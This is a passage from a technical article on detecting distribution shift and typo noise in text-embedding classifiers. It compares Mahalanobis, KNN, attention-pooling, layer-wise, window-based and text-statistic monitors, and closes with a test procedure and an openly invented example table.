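Averaged over the seven harmless and the seven harmful datasets, the Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm for 87% of the harmless batches and only 64% of the harmful ones. KNN raised an alarm for 86% of both. An alarm from either distance was therefore almost useless for judging whether accuracy had fallen. The relative Mahalanobis distance did better, raising an alarm for 39% of the harmless batches and 65% of the harmful ones. On the only two datasets that contain text, KNN distinguished the harmful shift from the harmless one well and the Mahalanobis distance barely did, but two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

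Nguyen and colleagues' own method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on some labelled reference inputs. If the model can easily do both, the batch probably lies in a different region from the reference inputs, and the method raises an alarm. With TabICL, it raised an alarm for 43% of the harmless batches and 95% of the harmful ones. For this comparison, they chose a setting for each dataset using shifted data that an operator wouldn't have, but a fixed setting gave similar average results.

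They also explain why no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the correct label for each input stays the same, the error rate is the share of inputs in M, and a shift changes it by

P_new(M) − P_old(M)

where P_old and P_new are the distributions of inputs before and after the shift. Suppose the assistant handles baggage complaints and flight changes perfectly. If complaints double at the expense of flight changes, the inputs shift noticeably, but the share in M stays the same and so does the error rate. A much smaller shift towards refunds could do more harm. A distance reacts to both, and without labels the operator doesn't know where M is.

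### Far from the data or from another distribution

A large distance isn't even firm evidence that a single input is OOD. Li and colleagues give two practical reasons and a general one, though they tested distances only on images.

The first practical reason is that the embeddings may not contain the information needed to tell ID from OOD inputs. To estimate how well any detector could separate the two using embeddings, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD embeddings. The classifier made errors on the harder datasets. Even with the largest image model they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on one of these datasets was more than five percentage points below 100%.

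Only some directions distinguish a given kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input from in-distribution inputs. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions for each OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required OOD examples, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

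The general argument concerns probability. How likely an input x is to be OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and the training data give information only about the denominator. In Li and colleagues' example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A value of −3 is three standard deviations from the ID mean, so a distance monitor would flag it. Yet it is almost 3,000 times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD one. A value of 1.5 would pass, although it is 2.7 times as likely under the OOD distribution. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the value −3 would be about 55 times as likely under the OOD distribution, but its distance from the ID mean would be exactly the same.

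An operator can accept this argument and still use distances to monitor a stream. With a fixed encoder and reference set, the same distribution of inputs gives the same distribution of distances, so if the distances of new inputs follow a different distribution from those of held-out reference inputs, the input distribution must have changed. The operator doesn't need to know p(x | OOD) or decide which inputs are OOD. In the example, the average squared distance from the ID mean is 1 for ID values and 5 for OOD values, so a modest sample would be enough to detect the change.

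Inputs can change while the distribution of distances stays the same, so stable distances don't rule out drift. Distance also doesn't measure error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but they object that success on one shift doesn't guarantee success on the next. Fine-tuned RoBERTa's near-perfect detection of new intents is an example of such a success in text.

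### Geometric change and lost accuracy

One recent result seems to support a close link between geometry and errors. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, injected Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers and not typos, into 26 sentence-embedding models at 51 levels. Raju's main measure of geometric change works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of texts from their clean embeddings.
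2. Compute the same distances from the noisy embeddings of the same texts.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the noise hasn't changed their order.
4. Subtract the correlation from 1.

| Noise level | Geometric change | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.208 | 2.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.488 | 9.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.813 | 22.5% |

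The rank correlation between geometric change and lost accuracy was 0.927. Two other measures of change did equally well, at 0.937 and 0.935.

Much of this agreement comes from the design of the experiment. More noise changes the geometry more and also lowers accuracy, so any quantity that rises steadily with the noise, including the noise level itself, will correlate strongly with the loss of accuracy. A harder test is whether equal amounts of geometric change from different causes lower accuracy equally. Raju's second experiment comes closer to this because it combines Gaussian noise with two other changes to the model, lower numerical precision and small added weights. The correlations on 15 language models were still between 0.90 and 0.92, but the strength of the changes also varied widely, which again makes a high correlation more likely.

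Other results from Raju suggest that equal changes in geometry can come with different losses in accuracy. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed the geometry by 0.251 on average across 23 pairs of models. In the noise experiment, a change of that size accompanies a loss in accuracy of roughly 3 to 5%. Developers use instruction tuning to make models more useful, so a similar loss seems unlikely, although Raju didn't measure accuracy for these pairs. One of the other two measures, the Procrustes distance, also raised false alarms in 44% of the cases in which accuracy had fallen by less than 1%.

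### Clean and noisy copies of the same text

The more important limitation for a drift monitor is that Raju compares clean and noisy versions of the same inputs. A live monitor receives "chnage my flight to Friday" without the message the customer meant to type, so it can only compare it with other people's messages. This unpaired comparison is much less sensitive than Raju's paired one.

Suppose clean embeddings have 768 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a variance of 1. One kind of noise moves every embedding 5 units in a random direction. Another replaces every embedding with that of another ordinary text chosen at random.

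| Noise | Typical distance from the clean copy | AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moves each embedding by 5 units | 5 | 0.67 |
| Replaces each embedding with another ordinary one | 39 | 0.50 |

The replacement destroys everything the embedding contained about the message, so a classifier that relies on it could do no better than guess. Comparing the noisy embeddings with clean copies would make the damage obvious, and Raju's measure would be close to 1. Without clean copies, neither the Mahalanobis nor the KNN distance would detect the damage, because the noisy embeddings have the same distribution as the clean ones. A live monitor can detect the milder noise more easily, even though that noise might cause no errors.

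Raju also defines a stability measure that needs no clean copies. It splits the embedding dimensions into two random halves and checks whether both halves give similar distances between texts. The correlations with lost accuracy don't come from this version, so they aren't evidence that it would work on live traffic.

Operators have clean copies before deployment, so they can add noise to labelled, held-out texts and record each text's distance to the reference set, how far its embedding moves from the clean copy's, and how many answers are wrong. If errors rise while distances to the reference set stay flat, the monitor will miss this kind of noise. If the embeddings move but errors don't rise, an alarm would be unnecessary.

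Rescoring a fixed set of texts after every retraining is also a paired comparison, but it can only reveal changes in the encoder, because the set contains none of the new typos in customers' messages.

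## What detects noise better?

The distances can miss noise for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The table matches each remedy to the failure it addresses. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on other shifts, and none of the tests used text with random typos.

| Why the noise escapes | Remedy | Shifts in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging hides changes to single tokens | Attention pooling | New text sources |
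| The last layer has lost the traces of damage | Scores from all layers | New text sources and tasks |
| Damage shortens the embedding | Length normalisation | New kinds of image, blank and other artificial images |
| The shift is too small to show in one text | Comparison of whole windows | New topics, a gender shift, blurred images |
| The encoder removes the damage | Statistics of the text itself | Later online comments, a harder set of hateful texts |

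### Attention pooling

Averaging can hide an anomaly even when every token is abnormal. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts, where each token is a point in the plane. An ID text has tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while an OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No OOD token is close to any ID token, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a distance computed on the averages can't separate them.

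Their method, AP-OOD, changes the pooling inside the Mahalanobis formula:

1. Write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions, Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz̄ − wⱼᵀμ)². Here z̄ is the average of the text's token vectors and μ is the reference mean. Each wⱼ can be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix divided by the standard deviation along it.
2. Replace the plain average with a weighted one. For the direction w, each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(βzᵀw), so tokens that point along w count more. This is attention pooling. Every direction now has its own weighted average of the text.
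3. Pool the tokens of all the reference texts together in the same way, which gives a separate reference value for each direction.
4. Learn the vectors w from the reference texts. Training makes the average squared distance of these texts small, with a penalty that stops the vectors from shrinking to zero.
5. Score a new text by its squared distance, summed over the learned directions.

If β is 0, all tokens have the same weight. If there are also as many directions as dimensions, the formula reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

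We can check the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In an ID text, zᵀw is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96), and its product with w is 1.93, which is also the reference value. In an OOD text, zᵀw is 0 for both tokens, so they have equal weights and the product is 0. The squared distance is therefore 1.93² ≈ 3.7 for the OOD text and close to 0 for the ID text. Hofmann and colleagues trained a slightly different version on such points, which separated the two groups perfectly.

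The main test used PEGASUS, a summarization model, with XSum news articles as the reference set. The table shows the FPR95 for scores computed on the encoder's token vectors. FPR95 here is the percentage of OOD texts that pass.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum dialogues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 99.39 | 88.49 | 51.26 | 3.09 | 60.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 |
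| Deep SVDD | 74.20 | 36.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 27.84 |
| AP-OOD | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 |

The headline result of Hofmann and colleagues, a fall in FPR95 from 27.84% to 4.67%, compares AP-OOD with Deep SVDD, which learns to map the reference texts into a small sphere. AP-OOD improves more on the two standard distances, Mahalanobis and KNN, and most of that improvement comes from the two other news collections, which are the closest to XSum. The gain was much smaller in English-to-French translation, where the average FPR95 was 75.25% for AP-OOD, 80.27% for KNN and 80.49% for the Mahalanobis distance.

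These shifts were all changes of source, so the results don't establish that AP-OOD detects typos. The method has a good chance if a few damaged tokens keep unusual vectors that averaging would dilute. In Sjögren and Trygg's tagger, for example, scoring each token separately detected random words that pooled scores missed. But AP-OOD learns its directions from clean text. If the fragments of a misspelt word don't point along any learned direction, they get little weight and go undetected. And if the encoder has already used the context to repair the damaged vectors, changing the pooling can't reveal the damage.

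AP-OOD also requires the separate token vectors, which a commercial service may not supply. It is slower than the Mahalanobis score but much faster than running the encoder.

### Scores from every layer

Traces of damage that are gone from the last layer may still be present in earlier ones. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, found that the last layer was rarely the best one for detecting OOD text, and that the best layer varied with the dataset. Since an operator can't know the best layer beforehand, they combine all of them:

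1. Compute a distance score at every layer, separately for each class.
2. Do the same for the reference texts, so that each class has a collection of normal score patterns, with one number per layer.
3. Use an anomaly detector to measure how unusual the new text's pattern is for each class.
4. Keep the lowest result over the classes as the final score.

One anomaly detector, the isolation forest, splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits isolate it. Another, IRW depth, projects the data onto random directions and measures how central a point is.

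They tested these combinations on more than 180 pairs of datasets in four languages, with fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The cosine score below uses only the most similar training text, so it ranks texts in the same order as KNN distance with k = 1 on normalised embeddings.

| Combination | Mahalanobis, average AUROC | Cosine, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
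| Plain average over layers | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| IRW depth | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The gain for the Mahalanobis distance was small, and averaging its scores over the layers made detection much worse. One likely reason is that Mahalanobis distances can have very different sizes at different layers, so a few layers dominate the average. Cosines have the same scale at every layer, and averaging them did not make detection worse.

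Darrin and colleagues tested changes of dataset, not noise, but their approach could help with noise too. An isolation forest learns which patterns of scores are normal, so it can also treat an unusually small distance as abnormal. If typos raise the distance at an early layer and lower it at the last, the forest may flag the combination even though neither score alone would trigger an alarm. This won't work if the noisy patterns lie well inside the range of the clean ones.

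### Length normalisation

When damage makes an embedding shorter, the Mahalanobis distance can fall. *Mahalanobis++* addresses this by dividing each embedding by its length, both when computing the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. Across 44 image models with ImageNet as the reference set, this reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved the results for all but three models. Two of those three came from a training recipe that already produces embeddings with well-behaved lengths.

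The paper also tests detectors on 17 sets of artificial images that should be easy to detect. They include black and single-colour images, which often produce short vectors. A detector fails on a set if it lets through at least 10% of the images. With three different models, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the sets, while the normalised version failed on none. This is stronger evidence than most remedies have, but a blank image is a poor analogy for a misspelt message, which still has most of its content.

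As with the deep KNN score, normalisation discards evidence of damage that appears only in the vector's length. An operator can keep this evidence by monitoring length as a separate score, with alarms for unusually short and unusually long vectors.

Many text-embedding models already output vectors of length 1, so the remedy changes nothing for them. The operator would have to read the length before the model's final normalisation step.

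### Averaging over a window

A shift that is barely detectable in single messages can be easy to detect across a few hundred. In the dilution example, noise displaced five of 50 token vectors in random directions and raised the expected squared distance by 10, while clean scores had a standard deviation of about 39. The shift is therefore about 0.255 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of only 0.57 for single messages.

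Now average the scores of *n* independent messages. In units of the standard deviation of one score, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.645/√n above the clean mean. For the test to detect the noise 90% of the time (a power of 90%), the noisy mean has to lie a further 1.282/√n above that threshold. This gives

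n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.255)² ≈ 132

or about 130 messages. A service that handles 1,000 messages a day receives that many in about three hours.

This number rests on three assumptions, and the window has to be larger when any of them fails:

- Every message in the window has the noise. If only 10% of them do, the average moves a tenth as far and the window must be 100 times as large, about 13,000 messages.
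- The operator knows the clean mean exactly. If the estimate comes from 2,000 held-out texts, the window needs about 140 messages. With 200 held-out texts it needs about 390.
- The messages are independent. If each customer sends ten messages whose scores have a correlation of 0.1, the window needs about 250.

In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state the independence assumption for their test, which they demonstrate on simulated data. They divide the training data, a trusted reference window and the new window into batches, then measure how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch. They use a two-tailed t-test to check whether the differences between the two distances average to zero, so a change in either direction counts.

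The second tail is needed when noise makes texts look more normal. If noise lowers the average score by 0.255 standard deviations instead of raising it, a one-sided test for larger distances becomes less likely to raise an alarm as the window grows. The chance falls from 2.9% with one message to about two in a million with 132. A two-sided test with 2.5% in each tail detects a shift of this size in either direction 90% of the time with about 162 messages.

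Even a two-sided test of the average fails when noise raises some distances and lowers others by the same amount. Comparing the whole distribution of distances can detect the noise, because the spread has changed.

### Comparing the embeddings in a window

Instead of averaging distances, a monitor can compare the embeddings themselves. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, do this with a system called DriftLens. Despite the title, it detects only changes in P(X). DriftLens works as follows:

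1. Reduce the training embeddings to 150 dimensions by keeping the directions of greatest variance, and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Draw 10,000 random windows from held-out data and compute the distance of each from the training data.
3. Discard the largest 1% of these distances and use the largest remaining one as the threshold.
4. Compute the mean and covariance of each new window, and raise an alarm if its distance exceeds the threshold.

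It also repeats the comparison for each predicted class, which helps an operator find out where the change occurred. The distance is the Fréchet distance between two Gaussians,

‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2(Σ_bΣ_w)^½)

where b is the training data, w is the new window and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the centre has moved. The second term grows when the spread changes, whether the embeddings become more scattered or less.

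The Fréchet distance increases both when a group's centre moves and when its spread changes, so it suits corrupted texts that lie farther away but closer together, a combination that can mislead a score for single texts. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the centre of the corrupted texts moved by a squared distance of 20 and their variance in each dimension fell from 1 to 0.7, so the Fréchet distance is 20 + 100 × (1 − √0.7)² ≈ 22.7. Sampling error adds to this, so the distance would be about 25 for a window of 1,000 corrupted messages and about 2.6 for a clean window of the same size.

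But the Fréchet distance doesn't scale each direction by its variance. The move of 0.3 in the narrow direction of the first Mahalanobis example adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance but only 0.09 to the Fréchet distance. DriftLens also discards the directions of least variance in its first step, so it could miss noise that shows up mainly in those directions.

Greco and colleagues report that DriftLens outperformed four other window tests in 15 of 17 cases. Only one case resembled noise, and it used blurred photographs rather than text. Seven of the eight text cases introduced new topics. The eighth trained an occupation classifier on only female nurses and only men in the other jobs, then reversed the genders. The text embeddings came from fine-tuned classifiers, and Chen and colleagues found that the features of such classifiers can lose the traces of a non-semantic shift.

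### Statistics taken before the encoder

Even if the encoder gives damaged texts ordinary embeddings, the damage is still visible in the texts. The table lists four simple statistics, along with the clean texts each would wrongly flag and the noise each can miss.

| Statistic | Clean texts it would flag | Noise it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | Booking codes, web addresses, unusual surnames | Dropped or reordered words |
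| Share of unknown words | New product names, slang, foreign place names | Typos that form real words, such as "form" for "from" |
| Distribution of character sequences | A new topic, another language, a new message template | Reordered words |
| Perplexity | Lists, dialect, correct but rare technical text | Repeated strings, missing words that leave a fluent sentence |

Tokens per word is easy to compute because the text is already tokenized, but it is a weak signal for light noise. It rose only slightly in the GPT-2 prompts with one misspelt word.

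The unknown-word rate needs a separate word list, since current tokenizers can build almost any word from fragments. Suppose 2% of the words in clean messages are missing from the list, and typos double this to 4%. A noisy 50-word message has two unknown words on average instead of one, too small a difference for a useful alarm. But 100 noisy messages contain about 200 unknown words instead of 100. Clean batches would vary by about ten words if the words were independent, so the increase is obvious.

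Character n-grams, which are overlapping sequences of n characters, detect misspellings without a word list. With n = 3, "change" gives cha, han, ang and nge, while "chnage" gives chn, hna, nag and age, so the two spellings share none. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of statistic as one of several monitors for a classifier of toxic comments. It counts the n-grams in a reference batch and a new batch, and compares the two distributions by their Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance is the square root of the mean divergence of the two distributions from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no n-grams in common.

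If 2% of the n-grams in the new batch never occur in the reference batch and the rest keep their proportions, the distance is 0.10. Two clean batches also differ by chance, so the threshold should come from comparisons between clean batches of the same size. Xin and colleagues caution that this monitor can't show whether a change affects safety. They tested the system on later comments and another dataset, so its sensitivity to typos is unmeasured.

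Perplexity is the only one of the four statistics that depends directly on word order. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to the tokens. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Replacing one of them with a fragment that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to 17.8. In a text of 200 tokens, the same fragment raises it only to 10.6, so perplexity also dilutes the effect of isolated typos in longer texts. Recording the least probable tokens separately would avoid this.

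Perplexity can also flag clean text for its subject or style, as it did with the business reviews in Arora and colleagues' tests. It can fall when the noise is repetitive, because a language model can easily predict repeated strings. Hofmann and colleagues report a poor result for perplexity on the summarization task, with an average FPR95 of 63.21%, but they measured the perplexity of the generated summary, so their result doesn't show how well the perplexity of the incoming text would work.

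Like the distances, these statistics don't measure harm, but an operator can inspect the cause of an alarm, for instance by listing the unknown words that have become more common.

### Disturbing the model

Another idea is to disturb the model slightly and measure how much its embedding of a text changes, on the assumption that the change differs between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector of this kind. The detector runs the model once normally and 25 more times, each time with a different set of attention heads (the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) switched off. It then summarizes the changes in 77 numbers and computes their Mahalanobis distance from those of ordinary inputs.

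The detector's 25 extra runs brought no useful improvement. It did worse than a plain Mahalanobis distance on the embedding in 10 of 12 settings. In one of the other two, it led by 0.8 points of AUROC, and in the other every detector was close to chance. With film reviews as the reference set and newsgroup posts as the OOD texts, its AUROC was 86.8%, compared with 92.7% for the plain distance. Adding random numbers to the model's internal values instead of switching off heads gave 83.8%.

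These tests used new topics and classes, not noisy text, so a disturbance might still reveal typos. But there is no evidence to justify running the model 26 times per message.

A linear classifier trained on labelled examples did much better with the same 77 numbers, reaching 99.4% on the newsgroup posts. Balachandran explains the gap much as Li and colleagues do, arguing that without OOD examples a detector can't learn the direction in which such inputs differ.

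### Training on artificial noise

For noise, unlike new topics, an operator can make as many labelled examples as needed by damaging clean texts. A classifier trained to tell the embeddings of clean texts from those of damaged ones would use whatever traces of the damage remain in the embeddings, as Chen and colleagues' probe for swapped words did.

AP-OOD can also use such examples. Its supervised version still learns to give ordinary texts small distances, but also learns to give the sample outliers large ones. Hofmann and colleagues used up to 10,000 general web texts as outliers, and detection improved as they added more. Damaged copies of clean messages could replace the web texts, but none of these studies tried this.

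This approach can fail if the artificial noise differs from real noise. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the detector may learn the wrong boundary if the sample outliers don't resemble the inputs it later receives. For example, a classifier trained on swapped letters might miss scanning errors that turn "m" into "rn". The operator should therefore leave at least one kind of noise out of training and test the classifier on it.

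### A test procedure for noise

An operator can test any of these remedies beside the plain distances by extending the noise test outlined earlier:

1. **Freeze the monitor.** Choose the encoder, pooling, layer, covariance estimate, k and threshold before producing any noise.
2. **Set aside clean texts.** They must not be in the reference set, and neither must their damaged copies. Balachandran's detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on one class of documents because the class was still in the training and reference data. After its removal, the AUROC was 91.1%.
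3. **Damage the texts at several rates.** Test wrong characters, dropped words and reordered words separately, and read a sample to check the labels.
4. **Fix the direction of the score.** Decide in advance that a larger distance is abnormal, or use a two-sided score such as how far a text's percentile among clean scores lies from 50. Flipping a score after seeing the result makes even a useless one look better than chance. With 100 clean and 100 noisy texts, it would have an average AUROC of about 0.53.
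5. **Compute the AUROC at each rate, with two kinds of length matching.** First compare damaged texts with clean ones that had the same original length. Then compare them with clean texts that have the same token count after the damage. If only the first comparison detects the noise, counting tokens may work as well as the distance.
6. **Measure accuracy on the same damaged texts.** Put it next to the AUROC for every rate.
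7. **Include unusual but clean texts.** Booking codes, rare topics and messages from non-native speakers show how many false alarms each statistic would cause.

The AUROC also gives a rough estimate of the window size needed. If clean and noisy scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the shift in the mean score, measured in standard deviations, is √2 times the standard normal quantile at the AUROC. The table uses invented results for a Mahalanobis monitor. Its last column gives the number of independent noisy messages that a two-sided test of the average score would need for 90% power, assuming every message in the window is noisy.

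| Wrong characters | AUROC | Model accuracy | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 95% | – |
| 2% | 0.46 | 93% | 520 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 88% | 8,400 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 76% | 48 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 52% | 5 |

Based on these results, the monitor would detect the heaviest noise well but be nearly useless at 5%, where accuracy has already fallen by seven points. The scores are slightly reversed at 2%, falling below 0.5, and rise back above 0.5 between 5% and 10%, so at some rate in that range even a very large window would show no change in the average. An operator would need a second signal for light noise, and the unknown-word rate would be a sensible one to test first.
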